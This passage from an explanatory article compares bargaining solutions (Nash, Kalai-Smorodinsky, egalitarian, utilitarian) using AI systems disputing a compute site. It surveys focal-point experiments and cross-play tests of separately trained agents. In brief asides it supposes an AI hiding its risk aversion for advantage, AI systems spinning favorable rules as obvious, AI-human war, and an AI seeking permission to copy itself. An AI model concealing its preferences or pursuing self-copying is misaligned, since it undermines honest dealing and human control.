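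### Equal gains

The *egalitarian solution* gives both parties the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. At the compute site, this is (4.5, 4.5). The systems share with probability 3/4, and B gets sole use with probability 1/4.

*Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai 1977) develops this solution and variants that fix a different ratio between the gains. It satisfies *strong monotonicity*, which means that nobody loses when the feasible set grows, even if the players' maximum payoffs change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution does not have this property. Repealing the regulation in the example would enlarge the feasible set but reduce B's payoff under that solution from 4.15 to 3.43. The egalitarian deal is (4.5, 4.5) with or without the regulation.

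The proof of uniqueness starts with a square inside the feasible set, with one corner at the disagreement point, set to (0, 0), and the opposite corner at the egalitarian deal. If the square were the whole feasible set, symmetry and Pareto optimality would select the egalitarian deal. Strong monotonicity then guarantees each party at least as much in the full set. If the egalitarian deal lies on the Pareto frontier, no other deal gives both parties at least that much, so the solution must select it.

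The egalitarian solution gives up invariance to rescaling. Shifting a scale's zero point doesn't affect the outcome, but changing its units can, because gains can be equal only if the units are comparable. According to the Thomson passage in *Bargaining Solutions*, this can be desirable or a limitation, depending on the context. Someone dividing food between a starving person and a well-fed one will usually want to compare what each stands to gain. Vartiainen considers the egalitarian solution hard to justify as an account of how people behave, since their choices do not reveal a common unit.

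### The largest total

The *utilitarian solution* maximizes *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub>. Sole use by A gives a total of 12, compared with 10 for sharing and 6 for sole use by B, so the solution is (12, 0). B gets no more than it would without a deal, so it has no reason to sign.

The formula doesn't take the disagreement point into account, so it can leave B worse off than with no deal. If B had a fallback worth 1, the largest total would still be at (12, 0). Kıbrıs notes that one can restrict the choice to deals that no party would refuse. Here, that would give B exactly 1 and A the entire surplus.

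Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding up for granted. The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument for such a rule in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Suppose that a group and each of its members rank gambles by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

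The benefit is clearest when the parties don't yet know which dispute they will face. Suppose A and B are equally likely to contest the original site or another where their positions are reversed, with B having 12 at stake and A having 6. If they apply the Nash solution after learning which site it is, they share it either way, and each gets 5 on average. The utilitarian solution gives the site to whoever has 12 at stake, so each gets 6 on average, which both would prefer in advance. They could also average 6 each by applying the Nash solution once to the combined problem, but they would have to do so before learning which dispute they faced, and the loser would have to honor the agreement.

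But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Giving each party equal weight makes sense only if their units of utility are comparable, so the utilitarian solution can also change when one party's utilities are rescaled.

### Doubling B's units

We can see the drawback of that by doubling all of B's payoffs, which makes sole use worth 12 to B and sharing worth 8 but doesn't change B's preferences.

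| Solution | Original deal | Arrangement | Deal in new units | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 4) | Share | (6, 8) | Share |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (6.86, 3.43) | Share 6/7, A alone 1/7 | (6.86, 6.86) | Share 6/7, A alone 1/7 |
| Egalitarian | (4.5, 4.5) | Share 3/4, B alone 1/4 | (6.86, 6.86) | Share 6/7, A alone 1/7 |
| Utilitarian | (12, 0) | A alone | (6, 8) | Share |

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky arrangements stay the same. Under the egalitarian solution, B loses its chance of sole use and A gains one, because B's gains now look larger and B needs less of the site to match A. The utilitarian solution moves in B's favor because B's use of the site now seems to do more good.

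If we multiply B's original payoffs by *k*, the utilitarian solution gives A sole use when *k* is below 1.5, has the systems share when *k* is between 1.5 and 3, and gives B sole use when *k* is above 3. The egalitarian solution can land anywhere on the frontier between the two extremes, close to sole use by B when *k* is very small and close to sole use by A when *k* is very large. When *k* is 1.5, sharing gives payoffs of (6, 6), so the gains are equal and the total ties for the largest. Nash's uniqueness proof uses this relative scale, on which the Nash deal always has both properties.

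People can try to compare their gains because they have similar bodies and needs. If A wants to prove theorems and B wants to design drugs, it is much less clear what could make a unit of A's utility equal to a unit of B's. Their internal numbers don't help, because the units are arbitrary. If A and B both adopted the egalitarian or utilitarian solution, they would still have to agree on *k*, and bargaining over *k* amounts to bargaining over the site.

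One way to avoid dependence on units is to score each party's payoffs on a scale from 0 for no deal to 1 for its maximum. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the parties equal gains on this scale. Payoffs on this scale add up to 1 if either system has sole use and about 1.17 if they share, so this version of the utilitarian solution picks sharing whatever the original units. But both rules then depend on each party's best case, which has drawbacks.

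Payments between the bargainers can also help. Nash finds that bargainers who can pay each other and who value money at a constant rate should make the same profit. If the payoffs at the compute site were amounts of money, A could take the site, worth 12, and pay B 6. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions would all select this deal. The utilitarian solution would also give A the site, but it would not determine the payment.

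Rescaling a party's utility function does not change the Nash solution, but making the party more risk-averse can. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union negotiates with a candidate country that wants to keep a high tariff. When both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution sets the tariff at 1/2 of the maximum. When the candidate's utility becomes the square root of the tariff, which makes it risk-averse, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff falls to 0.38. Under either rule, a party does better if its opponent is more risk-averse, so a risk-averse AI system would have a reason to hide its aversion to risk.

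### The properties side by side

| Property | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes | Weak version only | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with even tie-breaking |
| Invariance to rescaling | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
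| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Never worse than no deal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The egalitarian solution is only weakly Pareto optimal because it can pass up a gain for one side that wouldn't hurt the other. If B could never get more than 3, and A could get 10 while B still got 3, the egalitarian solution would pick (3, 3).

No solution in the table has a "Yes" in every row, and the uniqueness proofs show that no other formula could. Any rule with Nash's four properties is the Nash solution, which fails individual monotonicity. For systems with no common utility scale, the table leaves the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which differ on whether a deal should depend on options that neither party ends up taking.

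### When lotteries are unavailable

Lotteries make the feasible set convex, but A and B may not be able to use them, because both would have to honor the result, as with the simulated war. The theory also assumes that the parties rank gambles by expected utility. Xu and Yoshihara (2020) point out in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems* that many researchers have questioned this assumption.

Without lotteries, the only possible outcomes at the compute site are sharing, sole use by either system, and no deal. The Nash solution is still sharing, and the utilitarian solution is still sole use by A. The other two solutions work poorly here because only no deal gives the systems equal gains or equal fractions of their maximum gains. Xu and Yoshihara note that the standard versions of these solutions may not be well defined when there are finitely many options.

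Without lotteries, one repair is to let the parties throw payoffs away. The egalitarian solution then becomes (4, 4), where the systems share and A destroys a third of its payoff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution becomes (6, 3), where B destroys some of its payoff instead. A more sensible repair is to maximize the smaller of the two gains, or the smaller of the two fractions. Both versions select sharing, so three of the four rules agree at this site once the lotteries are removed.

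Without convexity, the Nash solution has a different problem, because several deals can tie for the largest product. If the parties can't toss a coin in the symmetric version of the concert game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the two concerts tie with a product of 6. Xu and Yoshihara show that Nash's symmetry axiom splits into two requirements in such cases. The pair of concerts meets the first, that the mirror image of any solution must also be a solution, but neither concert meets the second, that the payoffs must be equal. Two people who both follow the Nash solution could therefore go to different concerts.

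## Is the Nash solution where strangers would converge?

Two systems that have never met can't work out which rule to use from the axioms alone. They could still reach a deal if each expected the other to use a particular rule, which would make that rule a focal point. Supporters of the Nash solution can argue that it is the natural focal point.

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, two army commanders want to stop advancing without a battle but cannot talk to each other. They can both stop at a river if each expects the other to see it as the obvious place. The river may leave one army with worse land, but its commander has no other line that the enemy would expect. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) distinguishes *label-based* focal points like the river, which have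 nothing to do with payoffs, from *payoff-based* ones such as an equal split or the largest total. The Nash solution would be payoff-based.

Schelling thought that focal points also matter to parties who can talk. If talks have a deadline, each side has to make its final demand at the last moment, without hearing the other's. Both can foresee which deal would stand out then, so that deal influences the talks from the beginning.

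### Four routes to the same deal

Of the four rules compared so far, only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions can be applied without comparing the parties' utilities. The main argument for choosing Nash over Kalai-Smorodinsky is that theorists with quite different models of bargaining kept arriving at it.

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed the oldest of these models in 1930. Suppose A demands (9, 2) at the compute site and B demands (3, 5). Giving in would cut A's payoff from 9 to 3, so A prefers to hold out as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 2/3. It would cut B's payoff from 5 to 2, so B's limit is 3/5. In Zeuthen's model, the party that tolerates less risk concedes next, so here B does. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that this party is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains. B's proposal has a product of 15 and A's has 18. If B now offers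 to share, with a product of 24, it is A's turn to concede, and the process ends at the Nash deal. The model assumes that each party knows the other's payoffs and follows the concession rule, which a stubborn party could refuse to do.

Nash published a second derivation of his solution in 1953. Both parties name a demand at the same time, and each gets its demand if the two are compatible. Every deal on the frontier is an equilibrium of this game, so Nash made the parties slightly unsure where the frontier lies. A party that raises its demand by 1% then gains 1% if the demands are still compatible and loses everything if they are not. In equilibrium, neither party wants to change its demand, so an extra 1% must add about the same risk for both.

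At (9, 2), an extra 1% for A is 0.09, which would reduce B's payoff by 0.06 along the frontier. An extra 1% for B is only 0.02, so A's increase is three times as risky as B's. At (3, 5), B's increase is five times as risky as A's. The risks are equal only at (6, 4), where each increase amounts to 0.04 in B's units. As the uncertainty shrinks, only equilibria close to the Nash deal have a good chance of producing a deal. This argument assumes both parties have the same beliefs about where the frontier might be.

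In the third route, which Ariel Rubinstein developed in 1982, the parties take turns making offers. Suppose that after each refusal the talks continue with probability *δ* and otherwise collapse, leaving both with nothing. Let *x* be the deal that A offers and *y* the deal that B offers. Each party offers the other just enough to make refusing pointless, so

*x*<sub>B</sub> = *δy*<sub>B</sub> and *y*<sub>A</sub> = *δx*<sub>A</sub>.

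It follows that *x*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub> = *δx*<sub>A</sub>*y*<sub>B</sub> = *y*<sub>A</sub>*y*<sub>B</sub>, so the two offers have the same product. The Nash deal lies between them on the frontier. As *δ* approaches 1, the offers move together and close in on it. The formulas give these offers at the compute site:

| Chance of collapse after a refusal | A's offer | B's offer | Product of each offer |
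|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (8.57, 2.29) | (4.29, 4.57) | 19.6 |
| 10% | (6.55, 3.63) | (5.90, 4.03) | 23.8 |
| 1% | (6.06, 3.96) | (6.00, 4.00) | 24.0 |

The other side accepts the first offer immediately. Going first is a large advantage when a refusal carries a high risk of collapse, but it hardly matters when the risk is 1%.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyzes two versions of this game, one in which the parties want to settle because talks might break down and one in which they are impatient. Each version has only one equilibrium without empty threats, and its outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible. The utilities and disagreement point used to calculate that solution have to match the source of the pressure. If the parties are unequally patient, the limit is a weighted Nash solution.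 For example, if B discounts the future at twice A's rate, A has a bargaining power of 2/3.

Rubinstein's result also depends on the parties being unable to commit to a demand in advance. Some researchers expect AI systems to be unusually good at making such commitments, so the result may apply less well to them than to people.

The fourth route, which Peyton Young proposed in 1993, doesn't require the parties to be very rational. He imagined two large populations, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in pairs and make demands. Each looks at a sample of past demands from the other side, chooses the best reply to them and occasionally makes a mistake. A run of mistakes can overturn an established custom. In the long run, the populations spend most of their time near the custom that is hardest to overturn, which is close to the Nash solution. A population whose members see larger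 samples has more bargaining power. Two strangers have no history to learn from, so the model applies to them only if they inherit a custom from others.

These routes are less independent than they look, because in each one a party compares the percentage by which it could raise its payoff with the chance of losing the whole gain. This comparison doesn't depend on the units of utility, and the two parties' comparisons balance at the Nash deal. A different model of bargaining can lead to a different solution. When Young changed the game in 1998 to require both sides to name exactly the same contract, the most durable custom was close to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

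Deriving the Nash solution also gives B no reason to use it unless B expects A to use it. A might know all four arguments and still think that monotonicity matters more, or might expect B to think so. Whether the Nash solution is focal therefore depends on what the parties expect of each other, and most of the available evidence about that comes from experiments with people.

### Equal money and equal chips

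When a bargaining experiment pays people in money, the researchers don't know how much utility each player gets from a dollar. Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf avoided this problem in a 1979 experiment, which they review in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf 1982). Their players bargained over 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize. If a player's utility is 0 for no prize and 1 for the prize, the player's expected utility equals their share of the tickets. The Nash solution therefore gives each player 50 tickets, whatever the prizes are worth.

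The players typed messages to anonymous opponents from separate computer terminals. In one game, the prize was $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. The eight pairs in which each player knew only their own prize split the tickets almost equally. In the eleven pairs who knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 tickets on average and the other got 33. A split of 75 to 25 would have equalized their expected winnings. Knowing both prizes shouldn't affect the Nash deal, but it moved the average agreement about two thirds of the way from an equal split of tickets to equal expected winnings.

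The near-equal splits among players who didn't know both prizes could support the Nash solution, or they could mean that people simply divide whatever they are bargaining over in half. Roth and Malouf designed a second experiment to tell these explanations apart. Players divided chips that they could exchange for money, and in some games each chip the first player received meant two fewer for the second. The first could get at most 75 chips and the second at most 150. The Nash solution would have given the second player 37.5 more chips than the first. When the players didn't know what each other's chips were worth, they settled on roughly equal numbers, with an average difference of between 2 and 7 chips, even though both could see the two-for-one trade-off.

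People were even more consistent when they bargained face to face. Roth and Malouf describe an earlier study by Nydegger and Owen, in which ten pairs divided 60 chips worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so both players got 40 cents. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash solution would have given each player 30 chips.

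Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. According to Isoni and colleagues, players split the tickets about equally unless the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, in which case agreements moved toward equal expected winnings. This makes sense if the player with the smaller prize is the one who argues for equal money, since making that argument requires knowing that the prizes differ. Players in this series of experiments also failed to agree in a modest share of games, apparently because they disagreed about which kind of equality to use.

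For AI systems, machine hours or dollars could be like the chips. If sharing the compute site means half the hardware each, the equal split is also the Nash deal. But in another dispute, an equal split of hardware could be far from the Nash deal, and a system trained on human negotiations might well expect its counterpart to propose the equal split anyway.

### When each side prefers a different focal point

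People are good at finding focal points when they don't care which one they find. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) describes an experiment in which people in Chicago imagined that they and a stranger would each be paid if they chose the same one of two skyscrapers. When the payment was the same for both players and both buildings, 90% of 60 respondents chose the Sears Tower, so two random respondents would have matched 82% of the time. In another version, one player would get $101 and the other $100, and which player got more depended on the building. Only 60% of 99 respondents then chose the Sears Tower, so two random respondents would have matched only about half the time.

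Those payoffs were imaginary, but Crawford and colleagues found the same problem when they paid players to choose between options labeled X and Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, and the expected rate of matching was 64%. When each option paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, the rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from coin tosses. It was 46% when the favored player got $6 and 47% when the favored player got $10. When the difference was large, most players chose the option that paid them more, but when it was ten cents, players who stood to earn more from X were less likely than their partners to choose it.

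At the compute site, A would get about 14% more and B about 14% less under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution than under the Nash solution. The difference between $5 and $5.10 is only 2%. If AI systems responded to conflicts of interest as these players did, the differences between reasonable rules would be more than enough to disrupt coordination.

Framing the problem as a negotiation seems to help. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment where two players at opposite sides of a board claimed discs worth money and got nothing if they claimed the same one. When the discs were worth 6 and 5, more than three quarters of players claimed the one closer to them, and pairs earned 65% of the available money, compared with 49% when neither disc was closer to either player. This benefit almost disappeared when the discs were worth 10 and 1. When players had 90 seconds to make visible claims and counterclaims,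 they mostly avoided wasting money, then tried to reduce inequality, and used closeness mainly to decide who got the larger share when an equal split was impossible. AI systems will often be able to talk, so these results are more encouraging than the skyscraper game. But they support convergence on efficient and fairly equal deals in general, and equality in this experiment meant equal money.

Strangers may also fail to converge on the Nash solution because several bargaining rules are well known. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) offered students $5 if they and a partner picked the same item from a set of three. When the set was James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% picked Tianjin, the only city. When it was Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% picked Shanghai, and the rest were split between the presidents.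 Yet 92% picked Shanghai from the same set when asked to match on the item that was different. Students could see that Shanghai was different, but most didn't rely on this when the other items were famous too. The Nash solution is distinctive as the only rule that satisfies Nash's axioms, but Kalai-Smorodinsky, equal gains and the largest total are also prominent.

Gneezy and Rottenstreich also discuss a study in which Dutch players often coordinated on the least famous city in a list, while English players mostly coordinated on the most famous city in a similar list. Each group did fairly well on its own, but a Dutch player and an English player might have done badly together. Systems from two developers could also do badly together, even if each coordinates reliably with copies of itself.

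### Choosing a compromise for other people

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that people find Nash's formula appealing. The study asked American adults to choose the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three groups of equal size. In one example, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger total (203 compared with 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201).

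Moore and colleagues used 18 such scenarios in which the two formulas favored different proposals, and collected 216 responses in each of four conditions. Without charts, 54% of responses matched the Nash product and 17% matched the utilitarian sum. With a chart that showed each total as an area, which should have helped the utilitarian sum, the figures were 76% and 12%. The Nash product also did better than a rule that protects the worst-off group and a version of the sum that penalizes inequality.

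These results count against the utilitarian solution, but they only indirectly support the claim that the Nash solution is a focal point. The participants were judging a compromise for other people, like arbitrators, and had nothing to gain from any of the proposals. They also saw every group's benefit in the same unit, and AI systems with different goals may not have a common unit. Moore and colleagues didn't include the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which is the Nash solution's closest rival. They also didn't ask participants to predict what someone else would choose, which is what matters for a focal point.

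Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to language models, describing the calculations in words instead of showing charts. When the formulas disagreed, GPT-4 favored the Nash product even more strongly than people did. When both formulas favored the same proposal, the choice should have been easier, but GPT-4 reliably picked that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt described the Nash calculation. It did better on a second set of scenarios with more varied numbers. GPT-4 was therefore probably responding at least partly to something other than the product. The smaller models' choices were closer to chance. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about the systems that might bargain over a data center now.

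### Focal points between unlike minds

Goldstein considers how AI systems and people could limit a war once it had started, and argues that they may lack the similarities on which focal points depend. Human enemies can spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose, and each can retaliate in kind if the other attacks them. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, and some of their data centers may be inside human cities. Even tit for tat requires some idea of which actions by one side correspond to which actions by the other.

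The same problem affects the division of resources. An equal split stands out when both sides want the same countable thing, but it is unclear what half would mean if people want clean water and an AI system wants permission to copy itself. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions avoid this difficulty, but the parties would have to know each other's preferences well enough to apply either formula.

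Two AI systems may have more in common with each other than either has with people. They may have learned from many of the same textbooks, which usually present Nash's solution first. That is a reason to expect each system to know the solution and to assume the other does too. But the textbooks also cover rival solutions, and each system has an interest in presenting the one that favors it as the obvious choice. Isoni and colleagues raise the possibility that sophisticated human bargainers do this too.

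The claim that the Nash solution is a focal point is therefore a weak prediction of what agents that have never met would choose. The Nash solution is probably the best single guess when the parties know each other's preferences, have no common unit to split and cannot commit to demands in advance. When there is something obvious to halve, the human evidence suggests that they would be more likely to halve it than to choose the Nash solution. Neither system should risk a damaging conflict by assuming that the other will use Nash's formula.

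The claim is stronger as a proposal, because people can create focal points. Schelling wrote of coordination problems that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key." The physicist Leo Szilard suggested publishing a price list for acts of war, and Goldstein adapts the idea by matching each human city to a computing cluster. Developers could similarly announce that their systems will use the Nash solution and train them to expect other systems to use it. The systems would then converge because of the announcement, and the same method would work for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if developers agreed on that instead.

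## What happens when the parties use different solutions?

If A follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution at the compute site, it demands 6.86. If B follows the Nash solution, it demands 4. But B can get at most 3.43 when A gets 6.86, so the demands are incompatible. Both systems get 0, even though the two solutions differ by less than 1 for either system.

Some mismatches do less damage. If A follows the egalitarian solution and B follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, A demands 4.5 and B demands 3.43. These demands are compatible, so the systems reach a deal, but it is inefficient. A could have had 6.86 without B getting less, or B could have had 4.5 without A getting less.

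### Clash and waste

The table covers every pair of rules. It assumes that each system demands what its own rule would give it, and gets exactly that if the demands are compatible.

| | B: Nash (4) | B: Kalai-Smorodinsky (3.43) | B: egalitarian (4.5) | B: utilitarian (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: Nash (6)** | (6, 4) | Waste: (6, 3.43) | Clash: (0, 0) | Waste: (6, 0) |
| **A: Kalai-Smorodinsky (6.86)** | Clash: (0, 0) | (6.86, 3.43) | Clash: (0, 0) | Waste: (6.86, 0) |
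| **A: egalitarian (4.5)** | Waste: (4.5, 4) | Waste: (4.5, 3.43) | (4.5, 4.5) | Waste: (4.5, 0) |
| **A: utilitarian (12)** | Clash: (0, 0) | Clash: (0, 0) | Clash: (0, 0) | (12, 0) |

In a *clash*, the parties demand more than there is and end up at the disagreement point. In *waste*, they reach a deal but leave part of the possible gain unused. When two rules pick different deals on the Pareto frontier, one deal is better for A and the other is better for B. The systems clash if each follows the rule that favors it, and they waste part of the gain if each follows the rule that favors the other. Every pair of rules therefore produces one clash and one case of waste, which is why six of the twelve mismatches are clashes and six are waste.

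Clashes are usually much worse than waste. The loss from waste shrinks as the parties' rules get closer together. If A follows Nash and B follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, A gets as much as it would if both followed Nash, and B loses only 0.57. A clash stays just as harmful, because both parties end up with no deal even when they nearly agree about what is fair. At the compute site that means idle hardware, but in other disputes it could mean war.

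The result of a mismatch also depends on the bargaining procedure. If the systems have to name exactly the same deal, every mismatch is a clash. In the concert game, for example, A and B still miss each other if A goes to hear Stravinsky for B's sake while B goes to hear Bach for A's sake. A more flexible procedure would let the systems keep talking after a wasteful deal and divide what was left over. That would be another bargaining problem, but they would have less to lose by failing to solve it.

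### Why a mismatch is likely

Drescher wrote that there are ways to trade for mutual benefit, "but they are multiple ways, and they don't mix." The parties would first have to agree on a method, and different methods favor different parties.

At the compute site, A does best under the utilitarian solution, followed by Kalai-Smorodinsky, Nash and egalitarian. All four deals lie on the frontier, so B's ranking is the reverse, which makes choosing a solution a bargaining problem too.

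Suppose the systems have narrowed the choice to Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash. If A follows Nash, it gets 6 whichever rule B follows. If A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky, it gets 6.86 if B follows that rule too and 0 if B doesn't. A should therefore insist only if it is more than 87.5% sure that B will follow Kalai-Smorodinsky, and B should insist on Nash only if it is more than about 86% sure that A will follow Nash. Two systems that knew little about each other would both do better to give way, which would waste a little but avoid a clash. But this calculation doesn't help systems whose developers have trained them to follow a fixed rule, and a system that expects the other to give way has a reason to insist.

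The timing of the choice affects which failure is more likely. If the positions at the site were reversed, A would prefer Nash to Kalai-Smorodinsky. So a developer who picks a rule before knowing what disputes its system will face can't easily pick one that always favors it. If two developers choose different rules this way, a clash is about as likely as waste. If they choose after the dispute has begun, each has a reason to pick the rule that favors its side, and that combination always clashes.

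### Training agents separately

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents meet. In this setting, normative disagreement arises when the agents were trained on inconsistent welfare functions. Symmetric games allow a fair coin toss, and they also always have an equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, which is a natural focal point. The experiments therefore focused on asymmetric bargaining problems and compared them with ordinary social dilemmas. Agents can still fail in a symmetric game, though, if their learning method doesn't lead them to use the coin toss.

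| Game | Is there a temptation to cheat? | Are there several reasonable deals? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric concert game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

The concert game has payoffs of (4, 1) for Bach and (2, 2) for Stravinsky. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. Both do best overall if each takes only its own color, but each has an incentive to take every coin.

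The bargaining version has two coins on the grid at a time. The players can collect the "Cooperation coin" only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the player of the matching color can collect the "Disagreement coin". The players' total benefit is largest if they always collect the Cooperation coin. A rule that also gives weight to equality lets the less favored player sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

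Stastny and colleagues used two kinds of learning algorithm. The first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy to do better against the other player's current strategy. LOLA also accounts for how its adjustment will affect what the other player learns next, which can make cooperation advantageous.

The second, amTFT(*w*), is a version of tit for tat for more complex games, and *w* is the welfare function that its designer chooses. The algorithm learns a cooperative policy that maximizes *w* and a punishment policy that minimizes the other player's reward. It cooperates until it detects a departure from the cooperative policy, punishes for a while and then goes back to cooperating. One choice of *w* was the utilitarian sum, *V*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub>, where *V* is a player's expected total reward,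 with later rewards discounted. The other was an *inequity-averse* function,

*V*<sub>A</sub> + *V*<sub>B</sub> − *β* × (expected gap between the players' recent rewards),

where a larger *β* means a larger penalty for inequality.

In *self-play*, an agent meets the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, it meets an agent from a separate training run, as it would if two companies had built their systems independently. The agents in cross-play may have trained with the same welfare function or with different ones.

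Judging the results by a single welfare function would have favored agents trained on it. For each function *w* used in a game, Stastny and colleagues therefore calculated

(*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best possible outcome) − *w*(failure))

and took the highest result as the *normalized score*. A pair scores 1 if its outcome is the best possible under either function and 0 if cooperation fails completely. In the concert game, a pair that always hears Bach together scores 1, and a pair that never meets scores 0. This is a generous measure, because a pair gets full marks for satisfying just one of the two principles.

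### What happened when the agents met

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, they did slightly worse than in self-play when they had the same welfare function and much worse when they had different ones. Since the algorithms could cooperate in the first two games despite the incentive to defect, the poor results in the bargaining problems seem to be due to the existence of several reasonable deals.

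The appendix gives exact scores for amTFT(*w*) in the bargaining Coin Game. Separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both were utilitarian and 0.95 when both were inequity-averse. They scored 0.12 when one was utilitarian and the other inequity-averse, and 0.92 when the two rules were swapped between the players.

The gap between 0.12 and 0.92 seems to arise because one pairing of rules leads to punishment and the other only to missed opportunities. Suppose the player who benefits more from the Cooperation coin is utilitarian and the other is inequity-averse. The less favored player sometimes takes a Disagreement coin, as its rule allows, and the utilitarian player punishes this as cheating. If the rules are swapped, the favored player would tolerate the other taking these coins, but the other never tries to, so there is nothing to punish. The paper doesn't state this explanation, but Stastny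 and colleagues found that agents in this game sometimes punished actions that served an impartial welfare function.

In the concert game, amTFT(*w*) failed in a different way. It didn't treat the other player's choice of concert as cheating, so it didn't punish it. It also had no way to respond to a disagreement, so each agent kept going to its own concert.

The LOLA results in the concert game are more worrying in one respect, because nobody had given those agents a welfare function. Different training runs of the same algorithm learned different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate. So two developers could end up with incompatible rules even if neither had thought about bargaining. In the bargaining Coin Game, LOLA mostly learned roughly egalitarian behavior. Stastny and colleagues labeled the runs that were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome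 "utilitarian", but the difference was small and caused little extra failure.

### How bad a mismatch can get

Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well mismatched agents can do. Suppose A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, and that each rule is an equilibrium when both follow it. A then can't get more than 6, its payoff when both follow Nash. If it could, A would have a reason to abandon Nash when B follows it, so Nash would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B can't get more than 3.43, its payoff when both follow Kalai-Smorodinsky. Even if the systems handle their disagreement perfectly, each gets at most the smaller of the payoffs that the two rules would give it. They can exceed this limit only if at least one of them gives up a strategy that protects it from exploitation.

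The parties can also do far worse. In a repeated game, an agent might enforce its rule by responding to the first violation with permanent punishment. Suppose agents A and B both do this but have different rules. When A follows its own rule, B sees a violation and starts punishing A. A sees that punishment as a violation and starts punishing B. Neither then gets more than it could have secured against an opponent that was only trying to hurt it. Stastny and colleagues prove that such policies can still be optimal for the welfare functions they are based on, because two agents with the same rule never trigger the punishments. A developer who tested a system only against copies of itself would therefore see perfect cooperation.

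The experiments have several limitations. Stastny and colleagues presented them at two workshops in 2021. The agents were small networks or simple tables playing very small games. Each agent knew the other's rewards, which real parties often have reason to hide. The agents could not explain what they were doing, while today's language models could at least tell each other which rule they follow. The amTFT tests compared only two welfare functions, neither of them the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

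The researchers also discarded runs of the concert game in which agents trained on the utilitarian function learned to go to Stravinsky. That makes sense in a test of what happens when agents actually follow different rules, but it means the results understate another risk, that a system will not learn the rule its developer intended. Two developers who both announced a utilitarian rule could still deploy agents that go to different concerts.

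The exact scores are therefore weak evidence of how often current systems would fail to agree. The experiments do show that an algorithm can cooperate well in social dilemmas and still fail when there are several ways to cooperate. As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues tested *norm-adaptive* policies, which can switch between rules, and these improved the results.

### Honest disagreement about fairness

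Unlike an agent with a fixed welfare function, people often change their view of what is fair to suit their position, apparently without noticing. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis about pay for two people, one of whom had worked for 7 hours and the other for 10. The person who had worked for 7 hours received $25, and participants had to say how much the other should get. Equal pay would be $25, and equal hourly pay would be about $35.71. Participants told that they had worked for 10 hours suggested $35.24 on average, very close to equal hourly pay. Those told that they had worked for 7 hours suggested $30.29, about halfway between the two principles.

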